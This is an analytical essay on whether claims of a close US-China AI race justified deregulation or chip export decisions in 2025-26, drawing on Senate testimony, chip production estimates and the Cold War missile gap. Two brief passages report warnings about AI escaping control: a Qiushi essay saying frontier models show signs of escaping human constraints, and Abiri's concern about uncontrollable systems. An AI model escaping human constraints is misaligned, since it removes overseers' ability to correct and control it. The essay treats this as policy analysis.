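The argument that a small gap justifies less regulation was much clearer on 8 May 2025, when the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), said senators would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance, so the committee's leaders had largely reached their conclusion before the witnesses spoke. Alper and Godoy reported for Reuters that the committee wanted to cut these barriers after DeepSeek "shocked the world", and that the technology industry had "seized on that development to lobby" for favourable policies.

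Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, opened his speech by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He didn't mention DeepSeek, and his evidence that regulation does harm came from Europe. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, that America's is now more than 50% larger, and that technology and shale oil and gas account for nearly all of the difference. Since shale has nothing to do with internet rules, the comparison can't show how much regulation cost Europe. China is also an awkward example for deregulation, because it has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023.

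Cruz then asked the four witnesses who was winning and by how much. Altman said America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time". Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said China was "certainly catching up", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "a close race". Cruz next asked how harmful it would be to make developers get government approval in advance, as he said Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous". After the hearing, Cruz told Fox News Digital that the consequences of losing the race to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

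Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, said several states were considering burdensome rules while "our lead against China is shrinking to about only six months", and asked Altman what a patchwork of such rules would do. He answered that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow developers down, and that he would accept a single, light federal framework.

Neither of them estimated the delay, and OpenAI had not done so in its March letter to the White House either. Smith did give figures for permit delays, saying that Microsoft typically gets state and local building permits for its data centres in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit takes 18 to 24 months. If a six-month lead is at stake, the wetlands permit looks like a more urgent problem than most AI bills.

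Other senators drew different conclusions from the same competition.

| Senator | What the race or DeepSeek was a reason for |
|---|---|
| Ted Cruz (Republican) | Light federal regulation, without approval in advance |
| Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | Avoiding a patchwork of state laws |
| Ted Budd (Republican) | Faster energy permits, and American leadership in open models |
| Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Technical standards, chip factories and closer work with allies |
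| Jacky Rosen (Democrat) | Banning DeepSeek from the devices of government and its contractors |
| Ben Ray Luján (Democrat) | Research funding, and more government capacity to test AI |

Rosen and Budd both named DeepSeek, but Rosen wanted a new restriction, while Budd worried that developers in poorer countries would build on Chinese models. Smith also said the United States could not influence other countries' rules if it had none of its own, which makes the race an argument for regulation. Most senators evidently used the idea of a close race to support a policy they already liked.

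### The ban on state laws and the AI Action Plan

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The ban's text doesn't mention China or DeepSeek, but Abiri notes that its supporters warned the US would lose the AI arms race to China without it.

A six-month lead is a weak reason for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, because nobody could know in 2025 whether America would be ahead, behind or level for most of that decade. The cost of complying with 50 different laws is a better reason, but it would apply even if China were far behind. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, so the race argument had not persuaded most Republicans to accept it. In December 2025 President Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

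Vance had promised in Paris that the administration's AI Action Plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, includes a promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Its passage on red tape doesn't mention China or DeepSeek, but China comes up elsewhere, including in an instruction to the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

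### Would deregulation preserve a lead?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help America win it. He says the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that being faster makes a country safer.

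Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. He sees little sense in giving up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. Others have used the same evidence to argue for deregulation, and percentage gaps are a poor measure in either case. He also conflates a model's lead with a country's. Any particular model loses its advantage quickly, but a country that keeps releasing better models can stay four months ahead for years.

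Whether regulation would shorten the American lead depends on how Chinese developers keep up. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and a new law delays them once, by a month. If Chinese developers work independently, the lead falls to three months. If they mostly copy American models, they have to wait an extra month for something to copy, so the lead stays at about four months. Officials who say that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models therefore weaken the case for deregulation, probably without meaning to.

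On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers and chemical companies plan over years, so a delay that hardly matters to them could use up much of an AI developer's lead. Altman gave a more direct example at the hearing, saying that OpenAI's new products often reach Europe late because of the process required there. This shows that rules can delay sales, but it doesn't show that they delay research. Michael Intrator, head of the data-centre company CoreWeave, complained mainly that conflicting state rules could trap his investments. A clear national law would solve that problem, and Abiri would presumably agree.

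His third objection is the most important if AI is as dangerous as many developers say. He argues that without oversight, AI will make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, and biological weapons easier to build after that. He adds that countries may eventually deploy systems they can't control. Because these capabilities spread, each country that drops its safeguards makes the others less safe too, so he calls the result "mutually assured deregulation".

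Rendall and colleagues add the danger of war. AI is hard to measure, so two countries could each believe they were ahead, or one could strike first because it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A false claim that a rival has caught up could presumably add to that fear.

### Is China in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, raised a more basic objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is largely an American construction. China clearly competes to build and sell AI, but that doesn't mean its government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

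People at the Senate hearing also meant different things by "race". Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. In that kind of race, price and trust may matter more than a few months' lead in capability, and sensible safety rules could help a country win. A lead of a few months might decide the outcome only in a race to superintelligence.

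The usual reply is that China invests heavily and that a lead could have great military value. Cruz cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its spending on AI in manufacturing and defence. Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect even a small lead to keep growing think the leader could eventually use its AI to disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or to build missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself finds it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Other scholars doubt this. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

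The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, which counts against the idea that only Americans are racing. China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but they also want to control the risks and set up a global framework to govern AI, as ABC News reported in September 2026. That month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of cyberattacks, data leaks and threats to China's political security, and named Claude and GPT as models that could help attackers. He was mostly worried about hostile people using AI.

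In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. The essay is good evidence that the party takes loss of control seriously enough to discuss it in its own journal, but weaker evidence that China would slow down, since American developers have issued similar warnings for years while building larger models. A country that is behind also gains if such warnings persuade the country ahead to wait.

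### What the public would accept

Most Americans seem willing to accept somewhat slower AI development for the sake of safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, surveyed just over 3,000 adults in 2025. About 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while about 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

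The poll didn't measure the effect of hearing that China is close on support for the rules. To measure it, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that China is close, then compare the two halves' answers. But even if the message cut support by 20 percentage points, a clear majority would still want the rules.

### Tighter control in 2026

By September 2026 Chinese models had come closer, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". The race language had not softened. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, as calling in August for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

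The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, and the White House later introduced a framework for testing new models before release. These steps ran against the reasoning of the May 2025 hearing, which implied that a smaller gap should have led to lighter rules. Fear of AI-assisted hacking evidently outweighed the worry about falling behind. The withdrawal kept the models from customers but did not necessarily stop Anthropic's work on the next ones, so it may have reduced the company's sales more than its capability.

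These measures partly test Altman's prediction that requiring advance approval would be "disastrous". In early December, about five months after the government let Anthropic restore its models, the company's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of every Chinese model. Five months is too short to rule out slower damage, and the American measures were probably lighter than the system Altman had in mind. American developers also have a stronger complaint than they did in 2025. The White House framework does not restrict open models after release, so Moonshot can keep offering its weights to Americans, while Anthropic has had to withdraw its best models from them.

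## Did exaggerated claims of parity mislead US policymakers in 2025?

Exaggerated claims of parity probably did not mislead US policymakers in most cases. A belief in Chinese parity might have influenced four US decisions in 2025. Officials restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April, allowed it again in July, approved the stronger H200 in December, and tried throughout the year to stop states from regulating AI. Only the H200 approval plausibly depended on an exaggerated claim, and that claim was about Huawei's chips rather than any Chinese model.

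### A test with three parts

A parity claim misled policymakers if it was false on the evidence then available, they believed it, and they would have decided otherwise without it. All three conditions are necessary because a true claim can change policy without misleading anyone, and officials can cite a false claim to defend a decision they would have made anyway.

Many of the claims are so vague that they are hard to prove false. "China is catching up" could describe a lag of one month or three years. Judging officials in hindsight can also be unfair. For example, Huawei published its plans for its next chips in September 2025, so officials could not have consulted them in July.

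It is harder to establish that policymakers believed the claims. An official who wants to allow chip sales has a reason to say that China already has good chips, whether or not he believes it, and officials in the same administration believe different things. The last condition, that the belief changed policy, is the hardest because several motives usually favor the same decision and any of them might have been enough.

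Even if a claim probably meets each condition, it may be unlikely to meet all three. For example, if there is a 70% chance that a claim was false, a 70% chance that officials believed it if it was false, and a 70% chance that it then changed their decision, the chance that it misled them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The best-known precedent is the missile gap, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched two Sputnik satellites that autumn. American intelligence agencies then spent four years lowering their estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviets had or would soon have.

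| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Date the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | Between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 | Mid-1961 |
| Actual number | 4 | 1961 |

The first two estimates come from a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, which the CIA (1970) later considered for its official history. The June figure is from a memo published by the State Department, and the September figures are from its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual number comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Newspaper readers saw even larger numbers from the columnist Joseph Alsop, who expected 1,000 Soviet ICBMs against 70 American ones in 1961, as repeated in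 *The Growing Missile Gap*.

The agencies could follow Soviet missile tests, but they couldn't see most of the places where missiles might be deployed. Stoertz wrote that analysts refused to treat a lack of evidence for missile sites as evidence that there were none. They relied instead on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, drafted a note admitting that the evidence on numbers was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". The agencies gave numbers anyway because military planners needed them.

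Analysts also estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it probably would. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Defense Department began giving Congress a probable number only in January 1960. Until then, people compared the most missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build.

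Several parties gained from the error. The Air Force, which usually gave the highest estimates, wanted missiles of its own. Democrats could accuse President Eisenhower of neglecting defence, and John F. Kennedy did so in his 1960 campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his son that what mattered was Americans' belief in Soviet power, not the number of missiles.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that the Air Force report behind Kennedy's claims was totally wrong, but not deliberately so. Kennedy had access to better information. The CIA director briefed him for two hours in July 1960, partly on Soviet missiles, but when Kennedy asked how the United States compared, the director referred him to the Defense Department.

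Better evidence ended the belief in a missile gap. McNamara said it took him about three weeks in office to learn that the Air Force was wrong. The intelligence agencies took until late 1961, when spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed what the CIA (1975) called an "information gap of major proportions". By then, satellite photographs of large areas of Siberia had shown no missiles.

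The missile gap itself doesn't clearly pass the three-part test. The estimates were badly wrong and Kennedy seems to have believed them, but the United States built most of its missiles after officials knew the truth. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines. He defended planning for the "worst plausible case", and such planning calls for a large force even when the estimates are accurate. The scare may have started programmes that were later hard to stop, but this is difficult to prove.

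### Models are easier to test than missiles

Anyone could download R1 on the day of its release, so the government could have tested it within weeks. But CAISI did not publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models until 30 September 2025, more than eight months after the release. For most of the year, officials had no published government test to check the headlines against.

Chip production is much more like missile production. Engineers can take a Huawei chip apart, but Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes. McGuire lists estimates for 2025 ranging from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips. Analysts now argue about wafers and memory much as analysts in the 1950s argued about how much floor space a Soviet factory needed to make each missile.

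### The H20 in April and July

The government justified the April restriction on H20s by citing the risk that they would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which has little to do with how close DeepSeek was to OpenAI. DeepSeek's fame may still have contributed to the restriction, since the House committee on China asked for controls on the H20 in January and published a report on DeepSeek in April.

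But most of what those lawmakers believed was true. When R1 came out, it was about four months behind o1, and Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models. If such facts persuaded officials to act, those officials were not misled. The most exaggerated claim in January was that good models need hardly any chips, and anyone who believed it would have seen less reason to restrict the H20.

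In July, when the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Huawei and others already had an equivalent. He was right about single chips. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, while RAND put the H20's processing power at a seventh of the H100's. The Huawei chip was therefore roughly four times as powerful as the H20 for training, although the H20's fast memory narrows the gap for running models.

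But Huawei couldn't make nearly enough of them. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June that the company could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. A week after the July decision, John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, said the H20 was "a stark improvement" over what China could make at scale, according to California Insider's *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*. Moolenaar and Bessent could both be right, because he was talking about quantity.

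Other officials defended the sale with arguments that assumed China was behind. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wanted to take business from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* reported that a month earlier he had put Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei.

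There were also strong reasons for the sale unrelated to Chinese technology. Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House on 10 July, and Rhodium Group wrote that Nvidia had gone from the main target of American technology controls to their "chief influencer". Lutnick linked the sales to rare-earth magnets, and Bloomberg's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) treated the decision as a possible sign of a wider deal. A better count of Huawei's chips would probably not have changed the outcome, because the Commerce Department already had a low count.

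### The H200 in December

There is direct evidence that officials relied on a parity claim. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported that Trump approved H200 sales after concluding that they carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. The source was one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who may have wanted to give a commercial decision a respectable reason.

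In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar quoted Bloomberg on what officials had concluded about Huawei. They had found that its 384-chip system, the CloudMatrix 384, performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip one, and they expected the company to be able to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. Moolenaar accepted the comparison of single systems but objected that a country's total computing power matters more.

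The production estimate was much weaker. Tom's Hardware contrasted it with reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 of the chips in 2026. If "a few million" means three million, officials were expecting five times that number. They had also estimated what Huawei "would be capable" of making, the same method that had led American analysts to overestimate Soviet missiles.

Huawei also had a stockpile of nearly three million Ascend dies, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for a Huawei shell company in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C needs two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.5 million chips at most. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Officials therefore had reason to doubt that China could make the chip in large numbers by itself.

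Huawei's output affects how much American chips would add to China's computing power. The table uses the 60% figure for the 910C and McGuire's assumption that Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in 2026. It treats an H200 as equal to an H100 in processing power.

| Huawei's output in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s | With three million H200s added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million 910Cs ("a few million") | 1.8 million | 4.8 million | 2.7 times |
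| 600,000 910Cs (reported plan) | 0.36 million | 3.36 million | 9.3 times |

Anyone who accepted the officials' estimate would have thought the sale much less dangerous than someone who used the reported plan. But even on their own estimate, three million H200s would have nearly tripled the new computing power available to China that year. (Actual sales were much smaller.)

It isn't clear who persuaded the officials. In his letter, Moolenaar accuses Huawei of promoting the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but in the headline of the Reuters article he cites, Huawei's chief executive says the United States is exaggerating the company's achievements. Huang had a much clearer interest in the claim. Officials had some warning of this, because Nolan had noted in November that Huang might have "his own vested interest" in saying China would win.

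Later events suggest that the estimate was too high. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba warned in November 2026 of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, after new American rules and Nvidia's halt to shipments. If Huawei had been making a few million good chips a year, the shortage should have been milder.

It is less clear that a lower estimate would have stopped the sale. Trump took a 25% payment on the chips and said that President Xi Jinping had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Bloomberg's analysts estimated that H200 sales in China could reach $10 billion a year, which would have brought the government $2.5 billion. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* placed the approval amid negotiations over trade, rare earths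 and Taiwan. AsiaOne later described the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing.

Some of the administration's reasons would also have applied if officials had known that claims of parity were exaggerated. A Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that officials cited the H200's 18-month lag behind Nvidia's newest chips. Sacks said the administration was partly trying to take market share from Huawei, which might be worth doing even if Huawei is weak. According to the Bloomberg story, some officials saw the H200 as a compromise because Nvidia had earlier pushed to sell a version of its newer Blackwell chip. With a more accurate estimate, officials might still have allowed sales, but of a weaker chip or in limited numbers.

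### The push against state AI laws

Officials and senators who opposed state AI laws in 2025 usually described China as months behind. Sacks called the contest "a very close race" when he warned against too much regulation in June (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). He estimated that China was three to six months behind, and Senator Cynthia Lummis estimated about six. Both estimates were reasonable on the evidence.

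The weak part of the argument was that nobody had measured how much delay state laws would cause. The administration had begun to deregulate before DeepSeek became famous, so a different view of the gap would probably not have changed its position.

### The case for distortion, and the case against

Looking at decisions one at a time may understate the effect of exaggeration. DeepSeek's fame could have changed what officials thought export controls could achieve. Officials who think controls achieve little will see little harm in selling chips, but official explanations would seldom mention that background belief. In June 2025, Sacks said that DeepSeek had shown how China could advance even with controls in place, according to The Japan Times.

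That belief came partly from misreadings of the $5.6 million figure, and it ignored that the chips DeepSeek said it had used for V3 were once legal to export. The H200 estimate fits this account, since officials accepted a figure for Huawei's output at least ten times the one Kessler had given Congress for the previous year. Huawei could have expanded production, but a tenfold increase in one year is very unlikely.

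Policy reversed between April and July without any sign that officials had changed their minds about Chinese models. The trade talks held in between are a likelier explanation. But believing that Chinese models are close behind leads some people to tighten controls and others to give up on them, so a false belief of this kind could have contributed to both decisions.

Officials' own statements are better evidence against distortion, because nobody who had simply accepted the January headlines suggesting that China was level would have made them. Only five months after those headlines, Sacks put the lag at three to six months, which was close to the measured lag. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, later testified to the House committee on China that the lag was "several months or more". In September, Lutnick described a larger gap, saying DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

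### A verdict on each decision

| Decision | Relevant claim | False at the time? | Believed? | Changed the decision? | Did exaggeration mislead officials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April | Chinese models are close | No | Probably | Perhaps | Very unlikely |
| H20 sales return, July | Huawei has an equivalent chip | True of single chips, misleading about supply | Bessent said so | Probably not | Unlikely |
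| H200 approval, December | Huawei's systems rival Nvidia's, and it can make millions of chips | True of single systems, probably false about supply | Probably | Possibly | Plausible |
| Push against state AI laws | China is only months behind | No | Yes | Probably not | Very unlikely |

For the H200, a rough guess is a 90% chance that the production estimate was false on the evidence then available, a 70% chance that Trump or his main advisers believed it, and a 40% chance that they would otherwise have refused the sale or limited it much more. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that a false estimate changed the decision. The 40% figure is the least certain, and records of the discussions could raise or lower it a lot.

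Officials estimated the lag in models to within a few months of the measured values, but they were less accurate about chips. In June, Sacks said Huawei was at most two years behind in chip design, but the plans Huawei later published include nothing stronger than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so by that measure Huawei is about three years behind or more. Sacks's mistake was understandable because the plans were not yet public, but his colleagues had less excuse by December.

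### Had Washington underrated China before January 2025?

Exaggerated claims can also lead people to correct an older mistake. "Before DeepSeek, people thought that Chinese AI models were years behind", Sacks said in June 2025, adding that "we realized that they are only months behind". If Sacks is right about the gap, officials were better informed after the DeepSeek news in January, even though many headlines exaggerated it.

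Suppose an official thought China was 24 months behind when the true lag was four months. If headlines then convinced him that China had caught up, his error fell from 20 months to four. He didn't necessarily make better decisions, though, because in a race, thinking a rival is closer than it is can be more dangerous than thinking it is further behind.

Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that export controls were based on the assumption that militarily important AI would need vast amounts of computing power, and that V3's low cost cast doubt on this. He wasn't relying on a misreading of the $5.6 million figure, since he also compared V3's chip-hours with those of Meta's largest Llama model. Still, V3's low cost doesn't show how much computing power the most dangerous future systems will need.

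There is little evidence that officials had been complacent. Sacks didn't say who "people" were, and he had a political interest in making the previous administration look naive. That administration had tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and restricted exports of advanced memory in December 2024, steps officials don't usually take against a rival they consider harmless. They may still have thought the controls were working so well that Chinese models needed little attention. Information about those models was publicly available, and Lee had named DeepSeek as one of three Chinese AI companies to watch in May 2024.

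Overestimating the US lead could also have done harm, especially in preparing for AI-assisted hacking. Suppose the government expects a freely downloadable Chinese model to match today's best American hacking model in 24 months, and hospitals need 12 months to fix their software. It might reasonably let them wait a year to start. If the real lag is six months, the hospitals will be exposed for 18 months, from month six to month 24. An official who wrongly believed China had already caught up would have told them to start at once, which would have cut the exposure to six months.

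When Kessler gave Congress his low estimate of Huawei's output, he warned against "a false sense of security" and said that China was catching up quickly. After overestimating Soviet ICBM launchers during the missile gap, American analysts underestimated them during the 1960s by about as much, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, though the error was a much smaller share of a far larger force. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the underestimates lasted far longer than the missile gap had, and that the myth of constant American overestimation developed during the same period. If Huawei does release a chip stronger than the H200 at the end of 2027, officials who remember the inflated estimates of 2025 may be slow to believe it.
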